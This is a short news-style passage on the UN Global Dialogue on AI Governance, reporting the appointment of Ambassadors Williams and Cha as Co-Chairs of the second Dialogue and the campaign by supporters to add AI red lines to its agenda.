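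On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed Ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The civil society coalitions had urged the next Co-Chairs to attend the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December and consult people there on the agenda. Williams and Cha have to take the first Summary into account when they seek common understandings among governments. Their predecessors did not list red lines as an area of convergence, so supporters of red lines will have to persuade the new Co-Chairs to add the subject.
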